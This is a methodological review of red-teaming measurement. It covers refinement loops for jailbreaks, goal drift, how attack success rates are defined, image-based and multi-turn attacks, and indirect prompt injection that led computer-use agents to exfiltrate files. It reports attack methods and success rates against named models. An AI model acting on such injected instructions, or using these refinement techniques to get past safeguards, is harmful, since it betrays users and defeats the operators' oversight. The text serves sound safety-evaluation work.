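Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as a lower bound on the number of queries any attacker needs. A simple case contradicts this. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the assistant has a rule about prices, considers yes and no equally likely, and gets a reply that settles the question with certainty. That reply carries 1 bit, so one query is enough. But for a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 queries, or seven in practice.

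The formula is still wrong when replies are unreliable. If each reply is right 90% of the time, the formula requires about 12.5 queries. But if errors are independent, five queries meet the target, because the majority of five replies is wrong only 0.9% of the time.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which concludes that the attacker must gather log₂(1/ε) bits, or 6.6 in this example. Answering a yes/no question never requires more than 1 bit. The preceding steps only show that the attacker needs at least the original uncertainty minus log₂(1/ε). Here that is 1 − 6.6, which is negative, so the bound rules nothing out.

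The paper also derives a bound for questions with *K* possible answers:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂K − 1) / I

With two possible answers and ε at 0.01, the numerator is −0.01, so this version also sets no minimum. At this ε, it implies the simpler formula only when *K*, the number of possible answers, is at least 211. Extracting a hidden system prompt easily meets that condition because the prompt could be any of an enormous number of texts, but determining whether a jailbreak succeeded does not, since there are only two possible answers.

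A second problem with applying the rule to refinement is that the basic setup treats the queries as independent and identically distributed. In the refinement loop, the attacker bases the fifth prompt on the fourth reply. The attacker probably learns less from a fourth near-identical refusal than from the first, and a well-aimed clarification may get an unusually revealing reply. A jailbreak also has no single fixed fact to discover, since each new prompt has its own success or failure.

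The main theorem allows the attacker to adapt by using the largest amount of information that any single prompt could obtain. But Kaneko and Baldwin compare their results with a line based on their estimate of the information in a single query, which can be smaller. No adaptive attack in their tests on seven text models fell below that line, but this is an observed pattern, and a defender who used the formula to set a safe limit on queries would be relying on a minimum that nobody has proved.

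## Fixing the objective and scope before refining

Failed replies help a tester only while each rewrite still aims at the original objective. If the judge in a refinement loop counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, the attacker model can succeed by changing the subject, and nothing in the loop will detect the change.

At the museum, this could take three prompts. The first asks for the price of the blue vase, and the assistant refuses. The second asks what vases like this one usually cost, and the assistant refuses again. The third asks what makes a vase valuable, and the assistant answers at length. The program finds no refusal, logs a success and stops, although the assistant never gave the price on the tag. Each rewrite was a reasonable response to the previous reply, but together they gradually moved away from the objective, which is called goal drift.

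### Why a refusal-based score causes drift

A refinement loop keeps the prompts that score well and drops the rest. The model most often refuses prompts close to the objective of getting the price, because the operator's rule covers them, but it answers almost any question about glaze or local history. There are also far more harmless questions than ways of getting the price. If only refusals lower the score, the search will tend to end up with harmless questions.

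Using the target's replies can make this worse. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that spread a request over several messages. They argue that when an attacker bases each message on the target's last reply, a mild deflection early on can steer the rest of the conversation toward harmless topics. They also note that such a shift, if small, sometimes helps an attack by lowering the target's defenses, so a tester can't solve the problem by forbidding every change of topic or wording.

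Their attacker model is trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high reward. It writes all its messages before seeing any of the target's replies, so it does not refine from failures, but the reward creates the same kind of pressure. When the researchers rewarded it only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms, and the targets refused none of them. A judge model that compared the final replies with the original requests found no successes.

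The effect of drift depends on the judge. A judge that checks the objective gives drifted prompts low scores, so they waste queries and may use up the budget, while one that checks only for refusals wrongly counts them as successes. *GRAF* (2025) describes a test in which the objective was instructions for an illegal purchase, and a program that searched for stock refusal phrases counted a reply about the penalties as a success.

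The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Feng and colleagues ran a rival method, ActorAttack, against OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B on 520 harmful requests. When any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, ActorAttack succeeded on 88.3% of requests and the researchers' own method on 62.7%. When a judge model decided, the rates were 6.5% and 36.0%. Feng and colleagues attribute ActorAttack's drop to drift. Its exact size is uncertain, because they ran the rival method themselves and had an interest in the outcome, and a second classifier put ActorAttack at 19.2%. Still, most of ActorAttack's replies without a refusal were evidently not what the attacker wanted.

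### Keeping rewrites on the objective

TAP's topic check screens rewrites before the target model receives them. Mehrotra and colleagues illustrate it with a request for instructions on cutting down a stop sign. The evaluator keeps a rewrite that asks how a criminal would cut down a stop sign, because it still requests the same information, and removes one that asks how to fix a fallen stop sign, because it does not. The target would probably have answered the question about fixing the sign, so a refusal-based score would favor that rewrite.

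The evaluator compares every rewrite with the original request, not with the previous rewrite, because drift usually happens in small steps. In the museum example, the original request is "What does this vase cost?" The first rewrite, "What do vases like this cost?", is close to it, and the second, "What makes a vase valuable?", is close to the first. Comparing each question only with the one before it might pass both changes, while comparing each with the original request has a good chance of stopping the second.

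Mehrotra and colleagues tested how much the check helps by running TAP against GPT-4 Turbo on 50 harmful requests, with and without parts of the method.

| Version of TAP | Rewrites per prompt | Topic check | Success | Average queries per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4 | yes | 84% | 22.5 |
| No topic check | 4 | no | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching | 1 | yes | 48% | 33.1 |

Despite its name, the second version, "TAP-No-Prune", drops only one of TAP's two pruning steps, the topic check. It still keeps no more than the ten highest-scoring prompts after each step. Comparing the first two rows therefore isolates the effect of the topic check. The table provides no evidence about the other pruning step, because every version includes it.

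The clearest effect is on the number of queries. According to the paper's introduction, the version without pruning needed nearly twice as many, but by the table's figures it needed about two and a half times as many. Some of the extra queries were off-topic prompts that the check would have removed, and others presumably came from searches that ran longer before succeeding or stopping. The 12-point difference in success rate is six requests out of 50, which could be chance. Mehrotra and colleagues do suggest how pruning could cause it. If one step produces more than ten off-topic prompts, these can fill all ten places and push out every prompt that still pursues the objective.

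Branching made a bigger difference to success. The version without branching sends fewer queries, so the researchers ran it 40 times per request and counted a success if any run worked, but it still reached only 48%. Branching probably also makes the topic check practical, since a method that produces four rewrites can discard one and continue from the others.

The topic check has a blind spot, because it reads the prompt and not the reply. A tester can ask for the price of the vase and still get the year on the card. Feng and colleagues instead score the target's final reply against the original request. Their reward combines three scores between 0 and 1:

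reward = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

Alignment measures how well the reply matches the original intent, risk measures how harmful the reply is, and detail measures how specific it is. Because the formula multiplies by alignment, a reply on another subject gets no reward, however detailed it is. Suppose the museum's tester used the same formula, with risk standing for how far a reply breaks the price rule. A long answer about glaze might score 0 for alignment, 0 for risk and 0.9 for detail, for a reward of 0. Without the alignment term, its reward would be 0.45. A bare "$24", with scores of 1, 1 and 0.2, would get 0.6 with or without that term. Dropping alignment would therefore give the attacker model three quarters as much reward for the off-topic answer as for the price.

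Removing the alignment term from the training reward lowered the average success rate across three target models from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though the models refused less often. Most of the test requests had also been used in training, which may have raised both success rates, but this applied equally to the two versions. Since the refusal-only reward produced no successes, the 50.4% rate suggests that scoring risk and detail already keeps the attacker near the objective to some extent.

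A third approach is to prevent the attacker model from changing the objective. In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) test whether image generators will present false claims as convincing evidence, for example on a newspaper page. Each objective is a concrete statement about one entity that reliable sources show to be false. Their benchmark, EPIREAL, defines the claim separately from the kind of picture. During refinement, a language model rewrites the rest of the prompt. Its instructions forbid it to alter, weaken, replace or contradict the claim, and the program, rather than the model, adds the claim to the prompt. An attempt succeeds only if the image scores 5 out of 5 for conveying the claim, so a well-made newspaper page about something else fails.

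Other recent work also separates a fixed target from a changing method of attack. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks that unfold over a conversation, defines success as the judge's score reaching a preset threshold within a preset number of turns. One of its four categories covers attacks that revise their strategy, usually with the target unchanged. *MobileJailBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate phones, adapts the attack but keeps the forbidden consequence and the program that checks for it fixed. It also distinguishes agents that refuse from those that try and fail. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) similarly lists drift in meaning as a class of failure separate from refusal.

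### What belongs in the threat model

Keeping to an objective requires an objective precise enough to check. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, borrow the idea of a threat model from computer security, where it describes what an attacker is trying to do and with what means. Their version has three components:

- The success criteria, *s*, specify which replies count as undesirable for a given request. They represent the correct verdict, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks a company's policy.
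- The goal distribution, *D*, specifies the range of requests that the test is meant to represent and how often each kind occurs.
- The conditions, *C*, cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information, including whether they develop the attack on the target itself or on another model.

If *P* is a request drawn from *D* and *L*(*P*) is the target's reply, the simplest quantity to measure, with one plain attempt per request, is

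α = Pr[*s*(*L*(*P*); *P*) = 1]

α is the probability that a randomly chosen request gets a reply that meets the success criteria. A published attack success rate only estimates such a probability, because the tester uses a finite list of requests in place of *D* and a fallible judge in place of *s*. If the list does not resemble *D*, the rate describes a different set of requests, and the judge's mistakes distort it further.

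A tester also needs an aggregation rule, which turns the results of several attempts into one verdict per goal. An attack success rate usually gives the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. Counting a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds will produce a higher rate than allowing only one attempt, even if the target behaves identically.

A definition can be precise and still have no bearing on safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an undesirable reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus", a rule that anyone could apply consistently.

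For the museum, the tester should write down at least the following before sending the first prompt:

1. The success criterion, in words that a colleague could apply. Here, the reply must state the dollar amount printed on the tag of the item in the photograph.
2. Rulings on borderline replies, such as a wrong price, "a little over twenty dollars", or the right price followed by an apology.
3. The judge. A program can compare the number in the reply with the tag, and a person can decide any case that the program can't read.
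4. The goals and how the tester chose them. If the test is meant to represent the whole shop, the tester should pick items at random, after confirming that each tag is legible and that the rule covers the item.
5. The conditions, including the model version, the system prompt, the settings and whether each attempt opens a new chat.
6. The query budget and the aggregation rule, for instance up to ten attempts per item, with one correct price enough for a success.
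7. What a rewrite may change. The wording and the angle of the photograph may vary, but the item and the information requested may not.

A tester who discovers halfway through that the criterion was wrong can rescore the saved replies, but this only partly repairs the test, so starting again is safer. The old criterion decided which prompts the loop kept and when it stopped, so a loop with the new criterion would have produced different prompts and replies.

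A tester who wants only one example of a failure, such as the assistant revealing a price, needs to define the success criterion and the conditions, but not a goal distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to tests that produce rates for comparison, and acknowledge that red teaming often serves to show that a failure is possible.

### Twenty replies and three success rates

Suppose the museum's tester photographs 20 gift shop items, each with a legible tag, and asks the assistant for each price once. In this invented example, the assistant refuses 9 times, comments on the item without giving a price 5 times, gives a wrong price 3 times and gives the right price 3 times.

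| Reply | Number | Success if "not refused" | Success if "any price" | Success if "the right price" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 9 | no | no | no |
| Comment only | 5 | yes | no | no |
| Wrong price | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Right price | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Success rate | 20 | 55% | 30% | 15% |

The same replies give a success rate of 55%, 30% or 15%, depending on what counts as success. The choice between the last two depends on why the museum has the rule. If it wants to keep prices confidential, only the right price reveals anything, so 15% is the relevant figure. If it worries that visitors will insist on paying whatever the assistant quotes, a wrong price is at least as bad as a right one, so 30% is the better figure. The 55% figure is hard to justify whatever the reason for the rule, since 5 of the 11 replies it counts mention no price.

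Refinement widens the gap between the definitions. If the loop counts any reply without a refusal as a success, the attacker model could replace the question about price with a request to describe the item. The assistant might then answer all 20 prompts without giving a single price. The success rate would rise from 55% to 100% by the first definition and fall to zero by the other two. A reader who saw only the first figure would conclude that refinement had broken the assistant's defenses, even though the assistant had followed its rule every time.

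The aggregation rule matters just as much. If the tester had asked about the same vase 20 times and received the same mix of replies, there would be only one goal, and three replies would achieve it even by the strictest definition. Under a rule that counts a goal as achieved if any of 20 attempts succeeds, the attack success rate would be 100%. Both this figure and the 15% are correct, but the 100% measures whether a persistent visitor can get the price of one item, while the 15% measures how often a single question about an item reveals its price.

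### When the test prompts do not match the policy

Vague goals have also affected published results. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues. The prompts cover 16 categories from major AI companies' usage policies, with ten in each. Even without any jailbreak, judges counted 31% to 52% of the replies as successes, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% in some categories. Rates that high could mean that the models were very unsafe or that many of the prompts were harmless. One prompt in the adult content category, for example, only asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

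The researchers then compared the ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time, which forbade users to "perform or facilitate" political campaigning, including the production of campaign materials for specific demographic groups. They found that a compliant answer would clearly break the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not break it for two. In the examples Chu and colleagues published, Meta's Llama 3 refused the one clear violation.

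Most of the prompts were flawed because they asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden instead of telling it to do so. One asked whether it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups. Llama 3 replied that it could and asked for details. The prompt did not mention politics, and the model seems to have interpreted "campaign" as a marketing campaign. In the museum example, this would be like asking "Can you read price tags?" and counting "Yes" as a leaked price.

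Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks in the political category succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Only one of the ten prompts was a clear violation, so most of those successes must have been replies to prompts that were borderline or allowed. The classification is one team's reading of one company's policy, and another reader might well reclassify some of the seven borderline prompts. But even if all seven became clear violations, two of the ten would still have nothing to do with the policy.

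A refinement loop would carry over the fault in these prompts. If a topic check compares rewrites with "Can you generate campaign materials?", a rewrite that gets the model to list its abilities would pass, because that list fairly answers the original question. The check can keep rewrites from drifting away from the objective, but it can't correct an objective that was wrong from the start.

Comparing categories raises a related problem. If a model gives in more often on adult content than on crime, the adult content prompts may simply be milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving one class a beginner's test and another a graduate exam. Comparing the categories would make sense if each one's prompts reflected the requests real users send, because the rates would then describe how often each kind of failure occurs in practice.

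Checking the prompts beforehand takes work but is feasible. Ye and colleagues started with 1,586 candidate claims. Five people reviewed each one, checking whether it was false, specific, plausible and about an identifiable entity. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers selected 1,000 claims, 100 in each of ten categories.

### Disrupting an answer and delivering a message

Attacks through images also require distinguishing between changing a model's answer and making the model produce the content the attacker chose. Liu and Lao (2026) scored the two separately in *VisInject*. Their attack uses calculated pixel changes instead of refined instructions, but the scoring problem is the same. Before each attack, they fixed a short target phrase, such as an instruction to visit a certain website. They then asked four small open models ordinary questions, once with the original image and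 once with the altered one, and compared the answers. Using seven phrases, seven images and several combinations of models, they collected 6,615 pairs of answers.

A text-comparison program found that the altered image had noticeably changed the answer in 66.4% of the pairs. A judge model found some trace of the attacker's content in 50 pairs (0.756%), and the exact phrase appeared in 2 (0.030%). The judge rated 31 of the 50 as weak matches, such as the word "PRESIDENT" in an answer when the target phrase was a false claim about an election.

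Liu and Lao describe the gap as roughly ninetyfold, which fits the 66.4% figure. At one point they instead base it on the judge model's estimate that 46.6% of answers changed substantially or completely, which would make the gap about 62-fold. Their check on the judge is also weaker than it sounds, because the "human labeller" they compared it with was another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7.

The 66.4% disruption rate depends heavily on the choice of models. The pixel changes had no detectable effect on BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs, but altered nearly every answer from the other three models. Without BLIP-2, the same attack would have had a disruption rate of almost 100%. The goal distribution and the test conditions can therefore change a disruption rate as much as the success criterion can.

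The low delivery rate was measured for this particular attack on small models, and another attack might deliver its phrase more often. Liu and Lao suspect that the second stage of their method, which transfers the pattern onto an ordinary photograph, blurs the exact wording. If they had reported only whether the answer changed, the attack would have looked successful two times out of three. The museum prankster would have the same problem with a card that was meant to make the assistant say hello but made it ramble about the wrong painting.

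## Refinement against models that read images

When the target model reads images, the tester can respond to a failed reply by changing the wording, the picture or both. At the museum, the tester could keep the question and photograph the shelf from closer up, or keep the photograph and reword the question. If they change both at once and the next reply is better, they won't know which change helped. Trying every combination also takes many queries, since ten wordings and ten photographs make 100 pairs, more than the 90 queries that PAIR allows per objective.

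The meaning of an attempt can depend on its text and image together. "What number is on the white tag?" is about a price if the photograph shows the vase, and about a cloakroom number if it shows a coat. The operator's rule covers only the first case, and neither the question nor the photograph of the shelf breaks it alone. This complicates the checks against goal drift, because a topic check that reads only the text, as TAP's does, would pass the question whichever photograph came with it.

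### Three more ways to fail

The model may misread the picture. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a model correctly rejected a false claim about the word on a man's shirt, but then read "SHOW" as "SHUW". If the museum's assistant reads $24 as $74, the tester needs a sharper photograph, and rewording the question will probably waste queries.

The model may also ignore the picture and answer from the text of the question alone. The tester can check this by sending the same question with a photograph of a different shelf. If the answer stays the same, the photograph probably had little effect on it.

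Finally, the model or an upload filter may reject the picture itself, perhaps because a visitor's face appears in the background. The tester would then get a refusal whatever the question. If the same photograph sent with a harmless question, such as what color the wall is, also got a refusal, that would show that the picture is the problem.

Reading errors alone can noticeably lower a success rate. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) describes a test in which three small open models had to report a value shifted by a set amount, with the true value given either in an image or in a sentence. Across 120 scenes per model, exact compliance was 14 percentage points lower when the models had to take the value from the image, although the difference was not significant for one of the three. When the researchers supplied the sentence along with the image, compliance returned to the text-only level, so the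 drop came from difficulty reading the value rather than from the presence of an image.

### When pictures make a model more guarded

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models* that adding images to a text attack can make it less successful, even though images give the attacker another place to look for a weakness. They ran Chain of Attack, an existing text-only method that adapts each message to the conversation so far, on 60 harmful requests against three open models: LLaVA 1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision. It succeeded on 70.6% of requests on average. When they added generated images related to each message, the average fell to 57.2%.

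Most of that fall came from Llama, whose success rate halved from 63.3% to 31.7%. With 60 requests per model, that is 19 fewer successes, compared with 4 fewer against LLaVA and 1 fewer against Qwen. The size of the fall also depended on the kind of picture. With images made by a different published attack, the average success rate was 67.1%, only 6 fewer successes out of 180 requests. The result is good evidence that pictures can lower the success rate, but weak evidence that they usually do.

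Choi and colleagues attribute the drop to Llama's stronger defenses against images, saying that the model became more cautious when it recognized something dangerous in a picture. That is plausible, but a low success rate could also mean that the model misunderstood the requests. In a further test on 30 requests, the versions whose text relied on the picture for part of its meaning succeeded least often, at 47.8%, compared with 72.2% for text alone and 62.2% for the same text with a picture added. This time the researchers' explanation was that those versions failed to express the original request clearly, so some of the failures were probably off-target outputs and not refusals.

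At each turn, their own method, MAPA, tries the message with and without a picture and uses the replies to decide whether to continue, rewrite the message or go back a step. It succeeded on 96.7% of the 60 requests, against 70.6% for Chain of Attack. Part of the gap arises because MAPA sends several versions of each message and so uses more queries. When the researchers ran Chain of Attack repeatedly until it had used about as many queries, it reached 85%.

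Pictures contributed little to MAPA's success. On the set of 30 requests, the full method succeeded 88.9% of the time and a text-only version 82.2%, a difference of two requests per model that could easily be chance. Against LLaVA and Qwen, though, MAPA chose a version with a picture for most turns of its successful conversations, so the right use of images seems to depend on the model.

### The same 726 prompts on two generations of models

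People writing prompts by hand got a similar mixed result. In Van Doren and Ford's study, whose overall rates appear at the start of this report, each of the 363 prompts with an image had a text-only partner that used the same strategy. In the museum example, a photograph of the vase with "What does this cost?" could be paired with the written question "What does the blue vase in the gift shop cost?" In 211 of the image prompts, the words were harmful and the picture was harmless. In 89, the harmful text appeared inside the picture, and in 63, a harmful picture came with harmless words.

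A separate group of 17 trained raters scored the replies from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written a reply or whether the prompt had included an image. They produced 47,408 ratings of 2,904 replies. Text-only prompts were slightly more effective overall, contrary to the researchers' expectation, but Qwen VL Plus gave more harmful replies to the prompts with images.

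Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same prompts to a successor of each model, and 12 raters scored the replies on the same scale. The published attack success rates match the share of ratings above 1, so a reply that a rater scored as only "mildly harmful" counts as a success. The table adds the share of ratings of 3 or more, calculated from the paper's counts, and the share that raters marked as a default refusal, a generic reply such as "I can't help with that."

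| Model | Harmful at all, prompts with images | Harmful at all, text-only prompts | Moderately harmful or worse, all prompts | Default refusals, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 30% | 15% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 26% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5% | 12% | 6% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 63% | 53% | 2% |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% | 43% | 1% |
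| Qwen VL Plus | 47% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% | 27% | 40% |

The paper's text gives quite different rates for some older models, such as below 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The figures above come from its tables, which are consistent with the first study and with the changes between generations that the researchers report.

By the published rates, the GPT models became more vulnerable, rising from 19% to 27%, as did the Claude models, rising from 9% to 19%, while the Pixtral and Qwen models improved somewhat. The GPT increase came entirely from "mildly harmful" ratings, which rose from 4% to 14%. Ratings of moderate harm or worse fell from 15% to 13%, and "extremely harmful" ones from 5% to 1%. Raters disagreed most often about the line between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful, and the second panel may have drawn it in a different place. Claude's more serious ratings also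 rose, so its increase is harder to attribute to a difference between panels.

The refusal column helps explain the effect of images. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that GPT-4o gave a default refusal to 83% of prompts with images but 40% of text-only prompts. Its low harm rate with images therefore came largely from refusing outright, much like Llama's extra caution in the MAPA experiments. Qwen VL Plus showed the reverse pattern, refusing an estimated 9% of prompts with images and 23% of text-only prompts, and images also weakened its safety the most. GPT-5 hardly ever gave a default refusal, and its harm rates for the two kinds of prompt were almost equal.

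Ford and colleagues say the Claude models had low harm scores because they refused most often in both generations. But by their own counts, GPT-4o and Qwen Omni gave far more default refusals. About three quarters of the ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 were for harmless replies that raters did not mark as default refusals.

The follow-up reused the same prompts, so it measures how well old prompts carry over to new models. Nobody revised them after reading GPT-5's failed replies. In the museum example, this is like asking an updated assistant last year's ten questions. If it passes all ten, it may have become immune only to those wordings, and a tester who started refining again might find new ones that work within the hour. The improvements in Pixtral and Qwen are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they look. A rise in attack success is more informative, because the prompts worked better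 on the new model even though nobody had adapted them to it.

### A dataset with a limit on refinement

Refining attacks against every new model takes a lot of resources, particularly when each attempt needs a new image. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) instead generated attacks against six open models and released them for reuse. The dataset contains 47,524 image-prompt pairs based on 7,826 harmful requests.

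Refinement plays a limited role in the dataset. In one of the five attack strategies, an attacker model converses with the target and revises both the prompt and the picture after each reply. The researchers allowed up to three image-prompt pairs per conversation and three retries per objective. Even if the first run doesn't count as a retry, that allows 12 exchanges, about an eighth of PAIR's budget. They describe the retries as a fallback, not a core part of the method. This strategy supplied 1,889 samples, or 4% of the dataset. A second strategy calculates changes to the pixels and then rewrites the text up to five times. The other three, which supplied more than two thirds of the samples, build each attack by a fixed recipe without using the target's replies.

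The researchers then drew 1,100 samples per strategy, 20 for each of 55 kinds of harm, and replayed them on models that had not been used to generate them. An automatic classifier judged the replies.

| Target | Capped conversation | Text rewritten up to five times | Three fixed recipes, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 16% | 61% to 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 49% | 71% to 85% |
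| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 8% | 56% to 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% | 44% | 3% to 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26% | 39% | 15% to 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 38% | 37% to 66% |

For most of these models, the fixed recipes did better than the attacks that used refinement, but this is not a fair test of refinement. The prompts were rewritten based on replies from small open models, and there is no particular reason to expect wording that got past one of those to work on Claude or GPT. A fair comparison would have required running the refinement loop on each target model, with the same number of queries for every strategy.

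The replays also show that the same update can make a model look much more robust or much less robust, depending on the attack used to test it. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the success rate of the capped conversations rose from 9% to 33%, while that of one fixed recipe fell from 56% to 3%.

Gallivanone and colleagues advise reading the attack success rates as relative to their classifier. They say that recent models rarely give a complete harmful answer, and that harmful content more often appears inside a long, otherwise harmless reply, which the classifier can count as a successful attack. They also count an empty reply, which probably comes from a filter, as a failed attack, and the Claude models returned many more of these than the GPT models.

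These results therefore aren't comparable with Franco's text-only tests of PAIR and TAP. Franco is a co-author of *PHANTOM*, and the two projects evidently share the list of 7,826 requests, but the text tests used the stricter panel of five judges. Nobody knows how many of the image attacks that panel would have accepted.

### Instructions that a model finds in a picture

In the tests so far, the attacker is also the model's user. In indirect prompt injection they are different people, as with the prankster's card beside the painting. The assistant could mention the card and still name the artist, start following the card's instructions, or follow them completely. Only the last is a full success for the prankster, so a useful study has to distinguish these outcomes.

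Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) come close in *VPI-Bench*. They built working copies of five services (shopping, travel, news, email and messaging) and placed a visible message in each asking for something the user had not requested, such as sending a private file to a stranger. Agents, which are models that can operate a browser or a computer, then carried out ordinary tasks on these pages in 306 test cases. Three judge models voted on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. The majority verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions.

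The clearest results are for two Claude models that control a computer by looking at screenshots.

| Copied service | Sonnet 3.7 attempted | Sonnet 3.7 completed | Sonnet 3.5 attempted | Sonnet 3.5 completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48% | 32% | 6% | 4% |
| Booking.com | 59% | 37% | 18% | 12% |
| BBC News | 19% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| Messenger | 59% | 46% | 54% | 51% |
| Email | 38% | 37% | 46% | 45% |

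Six models that worked only in a browser did worse, attempting the task in 95% to 100% of cases on the shopping, travel and news pages. But the message was also in the page's code, which browser agents can read, so those figures don't isolate the effect of seeing the message.

Cao and colleagues also classified the two Claude models' behavior in more detail. On the Booking.com copy, Sonnet 3.7 completed the attacker's task in 37% of cases and tried but failed in another 23%. In 17% it recognized the message as an attack and declined to act. In the remaining cases, about 24%, it neither acted on the message nor identified it as an attack. The benchmark has no category for an agent that only tells the user what the message says, so such replies would fall somewhere among the cases where the agent didn't attempt the task. Sonnet 3.5 recognized the attack on the same pages 64% of the time. On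 email, each model recognized the attack in fewer than 16% of cases, which suggests that the models didn't notice many of the email attacks that failed.

The user's request made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 97% of the time when it had to reply to emails, but only 17% when it had to summarize them. The researchers attribute this gap to how naturally sending a message fits into a job that already involves writing replies. A single average for email, 57%, would have hidden the difference.

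Other studies define success differently. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026), which tests a defense, counts an attack as successful if the model follows even part of the injected instruction. Under that rule, the 37% attack success rate against Sonnet 3.7 on the Booking.com copy could rise to as much as 59%, depending on how many of the incomplete attempts got the model to follow part of the instruction.

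A model that doesn't follow an instruction in an image can usually still read it. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that six models followed a single harmless instruction almost every time, whether it was given as text or inside an image. When each model received two conflicting instructions, one in each form, all six favored the text. The researchers ran 420 such queries per model, varying the order and which instruction was in the image, so the preference doesn't come from one unlucky wording. The prankster's card competes with the visitor's typed question in the same way.

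*VPI-Bench* used messages written in advance, and *Erase the Injected Region* deliberately did not adapt its injections to any defense. A persistent attacker would revise injections that failed. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with goals such as revealing private data. They found that earlier ways of putting instructions into images succeeded at most 18% of the time, while a loop that revised the instruction after each failed reply succeeded at least 47% of the time. Refinement accounts for only part of that gain, because their method also started from a better instruction. The method also required the attacker to send images to the agent beforehand and read its answers.

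## Refinement against models that make images

When the target model makes images, a failed attempt often still produces a picture. Suppose the museum also offers a postcard maker that draws whatever a visitor describes, but has forbidden it to show prices. The tester wants a postcard of the blue vase with a legible tag reading $24. As before, success is harmless and easy to check.

### Where a request can stop

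Commercial services usually run checks before and after the image generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes one example. A language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it breaks them. A monitor, another model trained to reason about the policies, then examines the text and images going into the generator and can stop the job. The monitor also examines the finished picture and can withhold it from the user.

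The table combines the two early checks and shows how a failure at each stage might look to the museum's tester.

| Stage | What it works from | What the tester sees if the attempt fails there |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the request | The description | A written refusal, an error message or nothing |
| Generator | The description | A postcard that misses the objective, such as a vase with no tag |
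| Check on the picture | The finished postcard | An error message or an empty frame |

A failure at the last stage is the hardest to learn from, because the tester gets the same error message whether the generator drew the tag perfectly or drew something harmless that the check wrongly flagged. If the service also shows that message for blocked requests, the tester can't tell whether the generator drew anything.

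In some services, the user talks to a chat model that passes requests on to the generator. The chat model can answer in words, either by refusing or with an analysis-only response, such as a description of the postcard it might draw. MediaPost, a trade publication, printed a harmless exchange about Snow White in which ChatGPT declined in writing, citing a policy on protected characters. The user objected that Disney and OpenAI had just announced a licensing deal. ChatGPT replied that the deal did not let it make new artwork of the characters for third parties, and the user took the question to Google's Gemini. Unlike an empty frame, each refusal gave a reason the user could try to answer, although a stated reason isn't always the real one.

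### Why someone has to look at the picture

OpenAI tested its whole chain on prompts written to produce forbidden images. With GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, one of the two models in the release, 79.4% of the prompts produced a harmless picture, 19.2% were blocked and returned no picture, and 1.41% produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. About four out of five prompts that failed to produce a forbidden picture therefore still returned a harmless one.

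The proportions depended heavily on the subject. Flare's chain blocked 84.5% of the prompts for sexual content, and 14.5% led to a harmless picture. For hateful content, it blocked 10.1%, and 89.5% led to a harmless picture. Someone refining prompts would therefore mostly see blocks for sexual content and off-target pictures for hateful content.

Such a picture comes with no explanation of what is missing, so a person or a model has to look at it. A yes-or-no classifier can check whether the postcard shows "$24", but it would return "no" both for a vase without a tag and for a tag reading $42. The instruction needs to mention the tag more clearly in the first case and the number more clearly in the second. *FLIRT*, the early feedback loop for image generators, passed on only this kind of classifier result. Later methods usually add a second model that describes what the picture contains.

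The second model makes errors of its own. If it misreads a correct $24 as $74, the loop will rewrite a prompt that had already worked. A generator also usually draws a different picture each time it gets the same description, so a missing tag may be due to chance rather than the wording.

### Assess, advise, rewrite

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, trained one image-reading model both to examine the pictures and to write the prompts. Their method, FGPI, repeats three steps:

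1. Assess. The model receives the objective, the last prompt, the resulting picture and the verdicts of automatic safety detectors. It writes an account of where the picture meets the objective and where it falls short.
2. Advise. It writes instructions for changing the prompt and gives its reasons.
3. Rewrite. It follows those instructions to write a new prompt, which the program sends to the generator.

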